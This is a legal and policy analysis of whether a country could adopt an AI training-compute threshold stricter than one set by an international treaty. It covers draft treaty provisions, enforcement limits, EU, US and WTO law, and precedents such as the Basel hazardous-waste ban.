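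Either government can block a run below 10^24 by refusing approval, but the two together cannot authorise an ordinary run above it. The position is less clear for the special exemptions in Article IV(4), under which the technical body may presume in favour of approving certain safe uses, because the draft doesn't specify whether that presumption also binds the inspectors.

It is debatable whether the draft permits a blanket refusal. The same paragraph requires inspectors to verify that a developer uses only approved training techniques, which suggests that their job is to examine individual runs. Refusing all runs above a chosen number looks more like changing the threshold, and Article III has a procedure for that. But a party that objected would have to go to the Executive Council, where the refusing government can block any finding against itself. In practice, the threat of retaliation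 is more likely to restrain governments. If American inspectors refused Chinese runs, Chinese inspectors could refuse American runs as small as 10^22.

A series of refusals is also a poor substitute for a published threshold. A developer can plan around a national cap of 10^23 before it buys chips and collects data, but an inspector's discretion is harder to plan around. The countries whose laboratories lose the most may also have had no part in the decision. If the aim is to let cautious countries go further while a revision is stuck, this draft gives that power to the two countries that already control the revision.

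### Thresholds and revision rules in other drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same caps as the draft by Scher and colleagues but a different political structure. Its 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. As in that draft, the head of the technical staff may change a threshold for thirty days. The Council then has 24 hours to seek consensus, after which a majority of the members present and voting decides.

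If all 15 vote, eight could keep the cut to 10^23 in force over the objections of both the United States and China. At the minimum quorum of ten, six could. This makes deadlock much less likely, so a cautious country has less need to act alone. But a government could be bound by a lower cap that it voted against, which may make the two leading AI powers less willing to join.

The drafts also differ in what happens to an individual run when a reviewer does not respond. Under *Article IV* of this second draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP goes ahead if the treaty's agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency may extend its review. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the run stops if either inspector does not respond. A cautious government can therefore obstruct training under the Scher draft by doing nothing, but under the second draft it would have to persuade an international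 agency.

Miotti and Wasil's proposed 2023 treaty expressly allows stricter national measures. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, and requires safeguards for those above 10^21, the Danger Threshold. Article XI preserves the right of any state or group of states to regulate systems below these thresholds. It also allows "additional regulations" at the national level for systems between the two, provided they do not interfere with the treaty's obligations. A country could thus lower its own ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A developer might object that "additional regulations" means conditions on training and not a ban, but a stricter ban would hardly interfere with a treaty meant to prevent dangerous systems.

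Article XI lets a country set a lower compute threshold and also adopt rules based on other criteria, such as benchmark scores or the presence of dangerous capabilities. A country that distrusted every estimate of algorithmic progress could regulate models by their capabilities and leave the FLOP threshold unchanged.

The treaty is vaguer about how the agreed thresholds would change. Scholefield and colleagues report that the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. The text includes no voting rule for these reviews and leaves later adjustments to an agency that the parties have yet to negotiate. If the parties disagreed about both the new threshold and the agency, the original threshold of 10^24 would remain, and a cautious party could go lower only through Article XI.

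*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the thresholds in three further proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap training at 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would both allow runs of up to 10^27 FLOP but require a licence from 10^25. These proposals differ so much that the same national law would mean very different things depending on which one was adopted.

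| Proposal | Cap, in FLOP | Oversight trigger, in FLOP | A national cap of 10^24 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | The same as the treaty's |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | 10^24 | 10^22 | The same as the treaty's |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | The same as the treaty's |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | 10 times lower |
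| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1,000 times lower |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1,000 times lower |

A dash means that Koopmanschap and Barten list no oversight trigger for the proposal.

A higher agreed cap leaves a country more room to set a lower one. Where training between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP requires a licence from the national government, that government could tighten its policy by refusing licences. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* also limit processing speed, to 10^20 and 10^19 FLOP per second respectively. At 10^19 FLOP per second, a training run takes more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a country could reduce how much training is feasible there by lowering the speed limit without changing the cap.

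The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has an oversight trigger, above which developers must undergo audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under the general rule, a country could require the same audits at a lower threshold. But it might not be able to call on the whole network to carry them out, because the other institutes would have agreed to audit only what the treaty covers.

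### Who would check a national number?

Suppose Canada keeps its cap at 10^23 while the treaty cap is 10^24. Canadian authorities would have to enforce the stricter cap themselves, because a run of 4 × 10^23 would break Canadian law but no international rule.

The treaty's reporting rules would make it much easier for a country to enforce a lower threshold on declared runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. If Canada set a cap of 10^23, it would already have to gather this information and could refuse any run whose estimate exceeded the cap. The draft requires no reports below 10^22, so a government that wanted a cap of 10^21 would have to build its own reporting system.

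Undeclared training runs are harder to police. The draft requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. It estimates that a 16-H100 cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes cheating impractical. But if Canada lowered its cap to 10^23 FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, Canada would also have to cut the monitoring threshold tenfold, to 1.6 H100s, which would cover nearly every pair of advanced AI chips in the country. Otherwise, it would have to accept that cheating had become easier.

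Smaller hidden clusters are also harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses cooling equipment similar to that of a hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. By Scher and colleagues' figures, those 100 chips could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in less than twelve days, compared with four months for 10^24.

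The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. A government also has better tools at home than abroad. It can demand sales records and electricity data, send inspectors into buildings and run sting operations against chip smugglers. Even so, a container of 100 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use that much power. Most large developers would probably obey a national cap because they have staff, investors and customers in the country, but a small group determined to break it would be much harder to catch.

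Canada could not count on the treaty's strongest tools either. A challenge inspection, in which foreign inspectors enter a suspected site at short notice, requires both credible information about activities the agreement defines as dangerous and the consensus of the Executive Council. The draft's whistleblower protections cover people who report violations of the agreement or other serious risks of human extinction. An engineer who reported a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP might fit neither category, so Canada would need to protect such people under its own law.

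Other countries would know even less about whether Canada enforced its lower cap. The technical body shares its information on declared runs with the United States and China, but has no general duty to share it with the other parties. This may not matter if Canada only wants to reduce risks on its own territory, but it does if Canada hopes others will follow, because they would have to take its word that it enforces the cap.

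To enforce a market-access rule, Canada would need to know how much compute a foreign developer had used. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would have an estimate, but Canada would have no right to see it. The agency in *Article IV* of the other draft may not share information about declared runs unless it finds a violation. Canada would have to rely on the developer's own declaration, as existing compute laws do. A treaty could easily solve this by requiring its technical body to certify, for any party that asks, whether a model's training exceeded a given number of FLOP. The certificate would not reveal code or data.

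### Three ways to write the clause

Suppose negotiators wanted to settle the matter in advance. Their treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, the parties have failed to revise the cap for two years, and one of them now wants to cut its own to 10^24. The following wordings are illustrations, modelled on clauses in existing treaties. The simplest is a plain floor, like the one in the Montreal Protocol:

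> Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from maintaining or adopting a training threshold lower than the agreed threshold.

Under this wording, the party could cut its territorial cap to 10^24 overnight without giving a reason. The cut would be lawful even if the motive were to hold back a foreign company with a large data centre in the country. The wording doesn't clearly cover a market-access rule, because "training threshold" might mean only a limit on training within the party's territory. Negotiators who wanted to include imported models would have to mention them explicitly.

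The word "maintaining" covers a country that becomes stricter than the treaty without adopting a new measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses relaxing a compute cap through a series of gradual increases. If the parties raised the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 and one country left its law unchanged, that country's limit would become stricter than the treaty's.

A second version adds a duty to inform the other parties:

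> A Party may maintain or adopt a lower threshold for training in its territory or for models offered there. It shall notify the Secretariat at least 60 days before a new threshold takes effect, stating the number, its scope and the counting method. In an emergency, it may instead notify the Secretariat within 48 hours after the threshold takes effect.

The party could still lower its threshold to 10^24, and nobody could stop it. A foreign developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 would have two months to move the run, shrink it or give up that market. The secretariat could keep a public list of national thresholds so developers would not have to search every party's laws. The clause should also state that late notice breaches the treaty but does not invalidate the national law. Otherwise, developers will use paperwork errors to challenge the threshold in court.

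The third version requires evidence as well:

> A Party may maintain or adopt a lower threshold if the available evidence indicates that the agreed threshold no longer provides the Party's chosen level of protection, and that level cannot be achieved by a less restrictive measure reasonably available to it. The Party shall publish its reasons and review the lower threshold every year.

Here the outcome depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the party only wants to hold the permitted capability at its original level, a tenfold cut offsets 3.3 years of progress at a factor of 2 a year, 2.1 years at a factor of 3, and 1.3 years at a factor of 6. After two years of deadlock, the cut to 10^24 is almost exactly right at a factor of 3 but too harsh at a factor of 2, and an opponent could cite the lower estimate. Because the wording lets the party choose its level of protection, the party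 could answer that it prefers to err on the side of caution.

The party would also have to explain why an oversight trigger at 10^24 would not give enough protection, since mandatory testing restricts developers less than a ban. That would be difficult without access to test results for models in the range it wants to forbid. A justification clause is therefore much fairer if the treaty body has to share its evaluations with the parties.

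Someone must also judge the evidence. If the treaty left that to a council that decides by consensus, and a national cut lapsed unless the council accepted it, the government that vetoed the international cut could veto the national one too. The clause would then fail during a deadlock, which is when it is meant to apply. Negotiators could avoid this by sending disputes to an independent panel and keeping the national threshold in force until the panel rules.

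There is little reason to require such evidence when a country restricts only training on its own soil, because the general rule already allows that and most of the burden falls at home. A market-access rule burdens developers in other countries, whose governments will want notice and some justification before they agree to it. A treaty could therefore use the plain floor for territorial caps and the stricter wording for imported models, much as the law of the sea gives a country more freedom to regulate its own ships than foreign ones.

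## Which other laws could block a lower national threshold?

Even if a compute treaty lets a country set a threshold below the agreed one, other laws may prevent it. The Netherlands, for example, could join such a treaty and still be unable to lower its threshold, because the EU's AI Act leaves little room for national rules. US states have the same problem with federal law, and any World Trade Organization (WTO) member that keeps out foreign models may have to defend that decision under trade law.

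A treaty that permits stricter national measures does not bind countries outside it. In a WTO dispute over genetically modified crops, the EU cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence. In 2006 the panel declined to take the Protocol into account because the complainants, the United States, Canada and Argentina, were not parties to it. A country that stayed out of a compute treaty could likewise ignore its clause allowing stricter national measures.

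### Can one EU member state go below 10^25?

Suppose the Netherlands wants a safety test for every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and offered to Dutch customers. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them. A recital only explains a law's purpose, but Article 1 also lists harmonised rules for placing general-purpose AI models on the market. The European Commission writes in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), available from EU Monitor, that the Act "fully harmonises" the rules for AI systems. Under full harmonisation, member states may neither weaken nor strengthen the common rules.

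The Dutch government probably could not defend a national test by arguing that it fills a gap in the Act, which requires no systemic-risk assessment for most models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Under full harmonisation, the absence of a duty is part of the common rule. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, makes the general point that the Act displaces national power over almost all AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them.

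The drafters allowed stricter national rules where they wanted them. Article 2(11) lets member states adopt laws more favourable to workers whose employers use AI. The Act has no similar clause for training compute.

A treaty that allows stricter national measures might not help the Netherlands either, because the EU might be the party instead. The Commission claims that only the EU has the power to conclude the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the convention overlaps with the AI Act. The convention allows a party to grant wider protection, but if the Commission is right, that party is the EU, and the Dutch government could use that freedom only by persuading the rest of the Union. The same reasoning could apply to a compute treaty that covered models offered on the EU market.

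### The exceptions in Article 114

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for single-market laws. That article contains two exceptions for states that want stricter rules.

Under Article 114(4), a state may keep a national law that already existed when the EU harmonised the field, for reasons such as public security and health. Denmark used this exception to defend its strict limits on nitrites in meat. In 2003 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to allow those limits and accepted that a state may assess a health risk differently from the EU legislature. But no member state is known to have had a compute threshold when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so none could use this exception to keep one.

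New national laws fall under Article 114(5), which is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence about the protection of the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU measure. The Austrian province of Upper Austria tried to use this provision to ban genetically modified crops. The Commission refused, and in 2007 the Court upheld the refusal because the province had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to its territory.

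A Dutch compute threshold would have a weaker case under these conditions, because the danger from a powerful model is not an environmental problem in the ordinary sense and is no greater in the Netherlands than in Belgium. Even if the Netherlands met the conditions, it would have to notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the law and must reject it if it would obstruct the internal market.

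By contrast, when the EU adopts a measure under its environmental powers, Article 193 allows any member state to keep or introduce stricter protection, provided it is compatible with the EU treaties and the state notifies the Commission. Germany, for example, set stricter limits on landfill waste than an EU directive required, and the Court accepted this in 2005. If the AI Act had been an environmental law, the Netherlands could have required its test at 10^24 FLOP by notifying the Commission, subject to the ordinary rules on free movement.

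Recital 9 also leaves a little room for national rules. It preserves national laws with other legitimate aims, such as labour law and child protection, where these are not specific to AI. A Dutch limit on the electricity that any data centre may draw could therefore survive, even if it slowed AI training. But it would be a crude substitute for a lower compute threshold, because it would restrict a film studio's servers as much as a training run.

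### The Commission's power over the number

If the Netherlands cannot lower the threshold itself, it can ask the Commission to do so. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when needed to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could change the number or add other thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission does not need unanimous consent from the member states, but the European Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council can block a delegated act.

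The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Most of the known pressure is to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). An internal note listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

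The legal test also supports a higher threshold. The threshold is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the leading models improve. A government that wanted to hold the permitted capability constant would instead need to lower the threshold over time. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements only as a reason to keep up with the state of the art.

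The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A worried government would probably find evidence about one dangerous model more useful than an argument for a new threshold, though the Commission would still make the decision.

### A ban on training before release

A territorial cap has a better chance than a market-access rule because, under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. If the Netherlands banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP in Dutch data centres, it could argue that the Act has not harmonised that activity and so leaves it to national law.

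*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum written for a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, supports part of this argument. It concludes that development before deployment arguably falls outside the Act. An opponent could reply that recital 1 expressly mentions restrictions on development, but Pistillo also cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital cannot override a law's actual provisions.

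A stronger reply is that the Act does affect training in some cases, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A Dutch ban would stop a company from training a model that it could lawfully finish and sell under those rules. The Court could see the ban as an obstacle to the Act's purpose, even if Article 2(8) excludes the training itself from the Act.

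The Netherlands would also have to satisfy the EU's free movement rules, which apply whether or not the AI Act does. A German company wanting to train models in Groningen could argue that the cap restricts its freedom to set up a business there. The Dutch government would need to show that the cap treats Dutch and foreign companies alike, protects an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. No court is known to have decided such a case, so the cap would carry legal risk, but the government would have a reasonable argument.

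The Dutch position would weaken once the developer began using the model. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo therefore thinks the Act can cover a system that a company uses only internally. If so, a Dutch law against such use would regulate something the Act already covers.

There is an exception for systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets it using EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from work that improves a product. A model trained to study deception in a laboratory would probably count as scientific, but a model that helps its developer build the next commercial one would not. The Netherlands would therefore have more freedom to regulate academic models than the commercial ones it is more likely to worry about.

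### National security and public purchasing

A member state that tried to avoid these laws by calling its threshold a national security measure could not rely on the exclusion in Article 2(3) for commercial chatbots. The article preserves member states' powers over national security, but it excludes only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. A commercial chatbot is not such a system, even if a government fears what terrorists might do with it.

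The Court of Justice also reads security exceptions narrowly. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou discusses the Court's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about data that telecoms companies hold. The Court held that the exception covers only what the state does itself. If a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies to those duties, and a compute threshold for private developers is such a duty.

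The Court also distinguishes a serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable from the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime. Evidence that a particular model could help someone attack the power grid would fit the description of a serious threat better than a general concern about models above 10^24 FLOP. Security arguments would therefore support a short emergency ban better than a standing threshold, though the Court would still review the ban.

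A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Gill-Pedro, of Lund University's law faculty, argues that a public authority's decision not to deploy AI falls outside the scope of EU law. On that view, the Netherlands could keep models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP out of its own ministries and hospitals, though this would not restrict private use.

### Federal floors and ceilings in the United States

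In the United States, the national government could adopt a lower threshold than a treaty requires, provided Congress has given it the power. Whether a single state could do so is a harder question, which depends on whether federal law sets only a minimum standard or also prevents states from setting stricter ones. The Clean Air Act does both. It generally lets states set stricter emission limits for factories and power plants, but it forbids them to set their own emission standards for new cars, although California may ask for a waiver.

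A compute treaty would not automatically determine whether a US state could set a lower threshold than the national one. In 1918 Congress passed a law to carry out a treaty with Britain protecting migratory birds, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a state's objections in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). That law allows states to give the birds further protection. Congress could do the same for a compute treaty, letting California ban training above 10^24 FLOP while the national cap stayed at 10^25. It could instead bar states from setting a threshold below the treaty's, even if the treaty allowed the United States as a whole to go lower.

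Federal law can also displace state law even when Congress has not expressly said so. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Congress had passed its own, milder sanctions and let the President adjust them, and the stricter state law undermined that plan. If a President were using the American compute cap to bargain with China, a state that lowered its own cap could face a similar argument.

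The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws in general. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

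An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption, only on the basis of the Constitution, a statute, a treaty or a rule that Congress authorised. The order therefore also asked for draft legislation, and in March 2026 the White House published recommendations under which states could not regulate AI development. A state cap on training would be a clear target, but states would largely keep control over where data centres are built.

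Members of Congress have proposed bills with similar aims, but as of October 2026 no federal statute that generally displaces state AI safety laws is known to be in force. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be hard to reuse against a compute threshold, which does not classify people by race or sex.

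Developers could instead argue that a state threshold interferes with trade between the states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states. The law applied equally to Californian and out-of-state farmers, and the Court refused to strike it down merely because it affected how farmers worked elsewhere. A Californian market-access rule for AI models would resemble the pork law because it would restrict sales in the state based on how developers had made the models. A court could still strike down a rule that favoured Californian developers, or one whose burden on trade clearly exceeded its local benefits.

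### Is an AI model a good or a service?

Trade law mainly concerns market-access rules. Roy (2015), in *Environmental Standards in World Trade*, notes that many environmental disputes have gone to the WTO, which has a dispute-settlement body, unlike the UN's environment programme. If a compute treaty's council decided disputes by consensus, exporting countries would have a similar reason to go to the WTO.

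If Canada banned the sale of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, wherever the training took place, the applicable WTO agreement would depend on what the customer buys. A robot with a model inside it is a good, while a subscription to a chatbot that runs on a server in Texas is a service. Downloaded model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to classify, and WTO members have never agreed on how to treat such digital products.

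Most leading models reach customers as online services, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would often apply. GATS requires a country to give foreign suppliers market access and the same treatment as its own firms only in the sectors it has listed in its commitments. In a case Antigua and Barbuda brought over online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that a US ban on remote betting amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. An exporting country could make the same argument against a Canadian ban on large models. Canada could answer that the ban was a safety requirement and that foreign firms could still sell smaller models in Canada.

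Goods fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and mandatory product requirements also fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). A compute threshold may not count as such a requirement, because it concerns how a developer made the model. But the TBT agreement covers production methods that relate to a product's characteristics. Canada would find it hard to deny that compute relates to a model's characteristics, because its reason for the threshold is that more compute produces more dangerous capabilities.

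### Discrimination and necessity

A threshold that is the same for everyone may still discriminate in practice. If no Canadian laboratory trains above 10^24 FLOP, the ban affects only foreign models, and Canadian developers gain customers. Under the TBT agreement, Canada would have to show that this effect came only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. A territorial cap at the same number would help, because Canada could then show that it held its own developers to the same limit.

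Canada could also argue that models above and below the threshold are not comparable products. The leading case is *EC–Asbestos* (2001), in which Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos and products containing it. The Appellate Body upheld the ban. It held that the cancer risk from asbestos was relevant to whether asbestos and its substitutes were "like" products, and that Canada had not proved they were. It also found the ban necessary to protect health, because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease and Canada's proposed alternative, controlled use, would have left some of the risk in place.

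The ruling gives a cautious country wide freedom to decide how much risk to accept, but compute is weaker evidence of danger than asbestos fibres are. A model trained efficiently with 9 × 10^23 FLOP may be more capable than one trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^24. An exporter could therefore suggest that Canada test each model for dangerous capabilities and ban only those that fail. Canada would then have to show that the tests miss too much, or that waiting for results would not give it the level of protection it had chosen.

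In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada successfully challenged an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, using the WTO's food-safety agreement. The Appellate Body let the EU choose its own level of protection but ruled against the ban because it was not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU's studies covered the general cancer risk of the hormones but not the specific risk from residues in treated meat.

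The food-safety agreement would not normally apply to AI models, and the TBT agreement does not require a formal risk assessment in the same terms. Still, a panel would expect evidence specific to the measure. If Canada relied on a study showing that AI in general could help attackers, it would face the same problem the EU had. Tests of models trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP would be stronger evidence.

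### The exceptions, and why trying to negotiate helps

A measure that breaks the basic rules of GATT may still qualify for an exception under Article XX, which covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. Article XIV of GATS has similar exceptions, plus one for public order that applies only when there is a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Under both agreements, the country must also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or use the measure as a disguised restriction on trade.

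*US–Shrimp* shows how that last condition works. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles as American boats did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban served to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, but ruled against the way the United States applied it, because exporting countries had to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their own conditions. The United States had also negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas without seriously attempting one with the four that complained.

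The United States then changed its guidelines to accept comparably effective foreign programmes and opened negotiations in Asia. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The United States had to make serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement, but did not have to succeed.

This ruling is the most useful of the three for a country in a treaty deadlock. If Canada had spent two years proposing a lower treaty cap and another party had vetoed it, Canada could show that it had tried to negotiate before acting alone. It would also need to be flexible. For example, it could admit a foreign model above 10^24 FLOP if the developer showed by other means that the model was no more dangerous than those Canada allowed.

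GATT and GATS also have security exceptions, but in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could review whether a government had met their conditions. The relevant condition for Canada would be an emergency in international relations. The gradual improvement of AI models is hard to describe as such an emergency, though a state-backed attack using one of those models might qualify.

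### When a treaty number counts as an international standard

A compute treaty could make Canada's lower threshold harder to defend under trade law. Article 2.4 of the TBT agreement requires countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. If the treaty's 10^25 threshold were such a standard, an exporter could ask why Canada had chosen 10^24.

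The treaty number would not automatically qualify as an international standard. In a dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that an international standard must come from a body open to at least all WTO members. The dolphin agreement did not meet this test because countries could join only by invitation. A compute treaty that admitted only selected countries would fail for the same reason. Canada could also argue that a binding treaty cap is not a standard, because the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory.

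If the number did count as a standard, Canada would have two further arguments. If the treaty expressly set a floor, Canada could argue that a lower cap follows the standard, since the standard itself invites parties to go further. And after several years without revision, Canada could argue that 10^25 FLOP had become ineffective because algorithms had improved. The complaining country would have to prove the contrary, as Peru did in a 2002 dispute over the labelling of sardines. The Appellate Body required Peru to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate for the EU's aims, and Peru succeeded.

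Under Article 2.5, a regulation that accords with an international standard and pursues a recognised aim is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Canada would in any case lose this presumption if it set a threshold below the treaty's, and would have to defend its choice if another country presented a plausible case against it.

### Retaliation without a ruling

WTO cases are slow, and losing one has limited consequences. The losing country must change its measure within a reasonable time, but it owes no damages for the past. If it refuses, the other side may raise tariffs, but only in proportion to the trade it has lost. After *EC–Hormones*, the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose sanctions worth $116.8 million a year. The system has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body became unable to hear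 appeals. It now has no members, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing.

A powerful country can also retaliate without bringing a case. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to act against a foreign practice it considers unreasonable, even if the practice breaks no international obligation. A country could therefore face US tariffs over a threshold that complies with international law.

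The EU's digital rules have drawn several such threats. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that had digital taxes or regulations. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the President could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers law he had been using, but Section 301 remains available.

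For a country with a low compute threshold, the threat of restrictions on chip exports may matter more than tariffs. A territorial cap reduces the need for chips to train large models, but hospitals, banks and ministries still need chips to run the models that the law allows. A small country would find this pressure hard to resist, and winning at the WTO several years later would not make up for the chips it had gone without.

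Retaliation is also less predictable than a lawsuit. A cap that applies only to training within the country is less likely to provoke it, because foreign companies can train elsewhere and keep their customers. A country that hosts large American-owned data centres would be an exception, because the cap would reduce the value of the owners' investment.

| Limit | Territorial cap below the agreed number | Market-access rule below the agreed number |
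|---|---|---|
| EU law, for one member state | Arguable for training before release, but untested | Almost certainly blocked |
| US federal law, for one state | No general ban yet, but a main target of proposed pre-emption | No general ban yet, but must not favour local developers or burden trade excessively |
| WTO law, for a country | Little exposure, since foreign models can still enter | Open to challenge; needs equal treatment, fitting evidence and an attempt to negotiate |
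| Retaliation, for a country | Less likely, unless foreign firms own the data centres | More likely, even if the rule is lawful |

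## What happened when countries tightened alone while a treaty was stuck?

The ban on exporting hazardous waste to poorer countries took 24 years to enter into force, and many governments did not wait for it. Governments have also moved ahead of treaties on asbestos, HFC refrigerants, oil tankers and greenhouse gases from ships. A treaty eventually followed in three of these five disputes. They give some idea of what could happen if a country lowered a compute threshold during a deadlock, although none of them involved AI.

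### Hazardous waste

In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention agreed to end exports of hazardous waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. Opponents argued that a conference decision was not legally binding, according to *Ban Amendment*, a history of the dispute by the campaign group Basel Action Network. In 1995 the parties therefore adopted the ban again, as an amendment to the Convention's main text. They reached consensus both times, but ratifying the amendment proved difficult.

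Article 17(5) requires ratification by three-fourths of the parties "who accepted" an amendment, and governments disagreed about which parties that meant. Supporters of the ban used the 87 countries that were parties in 1995, which set the target at 66 ratifications. Opponents used the current membership, so the target rose as more countries joined the Convention. By 2019, when there were 187 parties, it would have been 141.

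The conference settled the question in 2011, after an initiative by Indonesia and Switzerland, by agreeing to count only countries that were parties when it adopted the amendment (decision reproduced in Basel Convention, *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*). Croatia's ratification in September 2019 brought the total to the required 66 (Basel Convention, *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts*, 2019). When the ban took effect that December, 98 countries had ratified it (Basel Action Network, *Long Awaited Global Ban on Exporting Hazardous Waste to Developing Countries*, 2019). The opponents' method would have required 43 more. The drafters of a compute treaty could avoid this problem by stating which parties count towards the majority.

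Before the ratification count was settled, the EU passed a 1997 regulation banning exports of hazardous waste for recycling to countries outside the OECD from 1 January 1998. Earlier EU law had already stopped most exports for final disposal. Article 4(11) of the Convention allows parties to adopt stricter measures like these.

In the Bamako Convention of 1991, African governments agreed to ban imports of hazardous and radioactive waste from outside the continent. The Basel Convention allows such regional agreements if they protect the environment at least as well as it does. The Bamako Convention took effect in 1998, but its parties did not hold their first conference until 2013.

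*Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013) examined how these bans affected trade, using data on waste shipments among 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. The amendment was not yet in force internationally, but most countries that had ratified it had put the ban into their own law, so the study is largely a test of countries acting early.

Average shipments from rich to poorer countries doubled after the exporting country ratified the ban. The doubling alone does not show that the ban failed, because world trade in waste grew about fivefold between 1992 and 2008. Kellenberg and Levinson tested whether exports had grown less than they would have without the ban. In a simple comparison that allowed for distance and the size of each economy, shipments were about a third lower when the exporter had ratified. That gap disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between pairs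 of trading countries. Rich countries that ratified seem to have been heading towards lower exports anyway.

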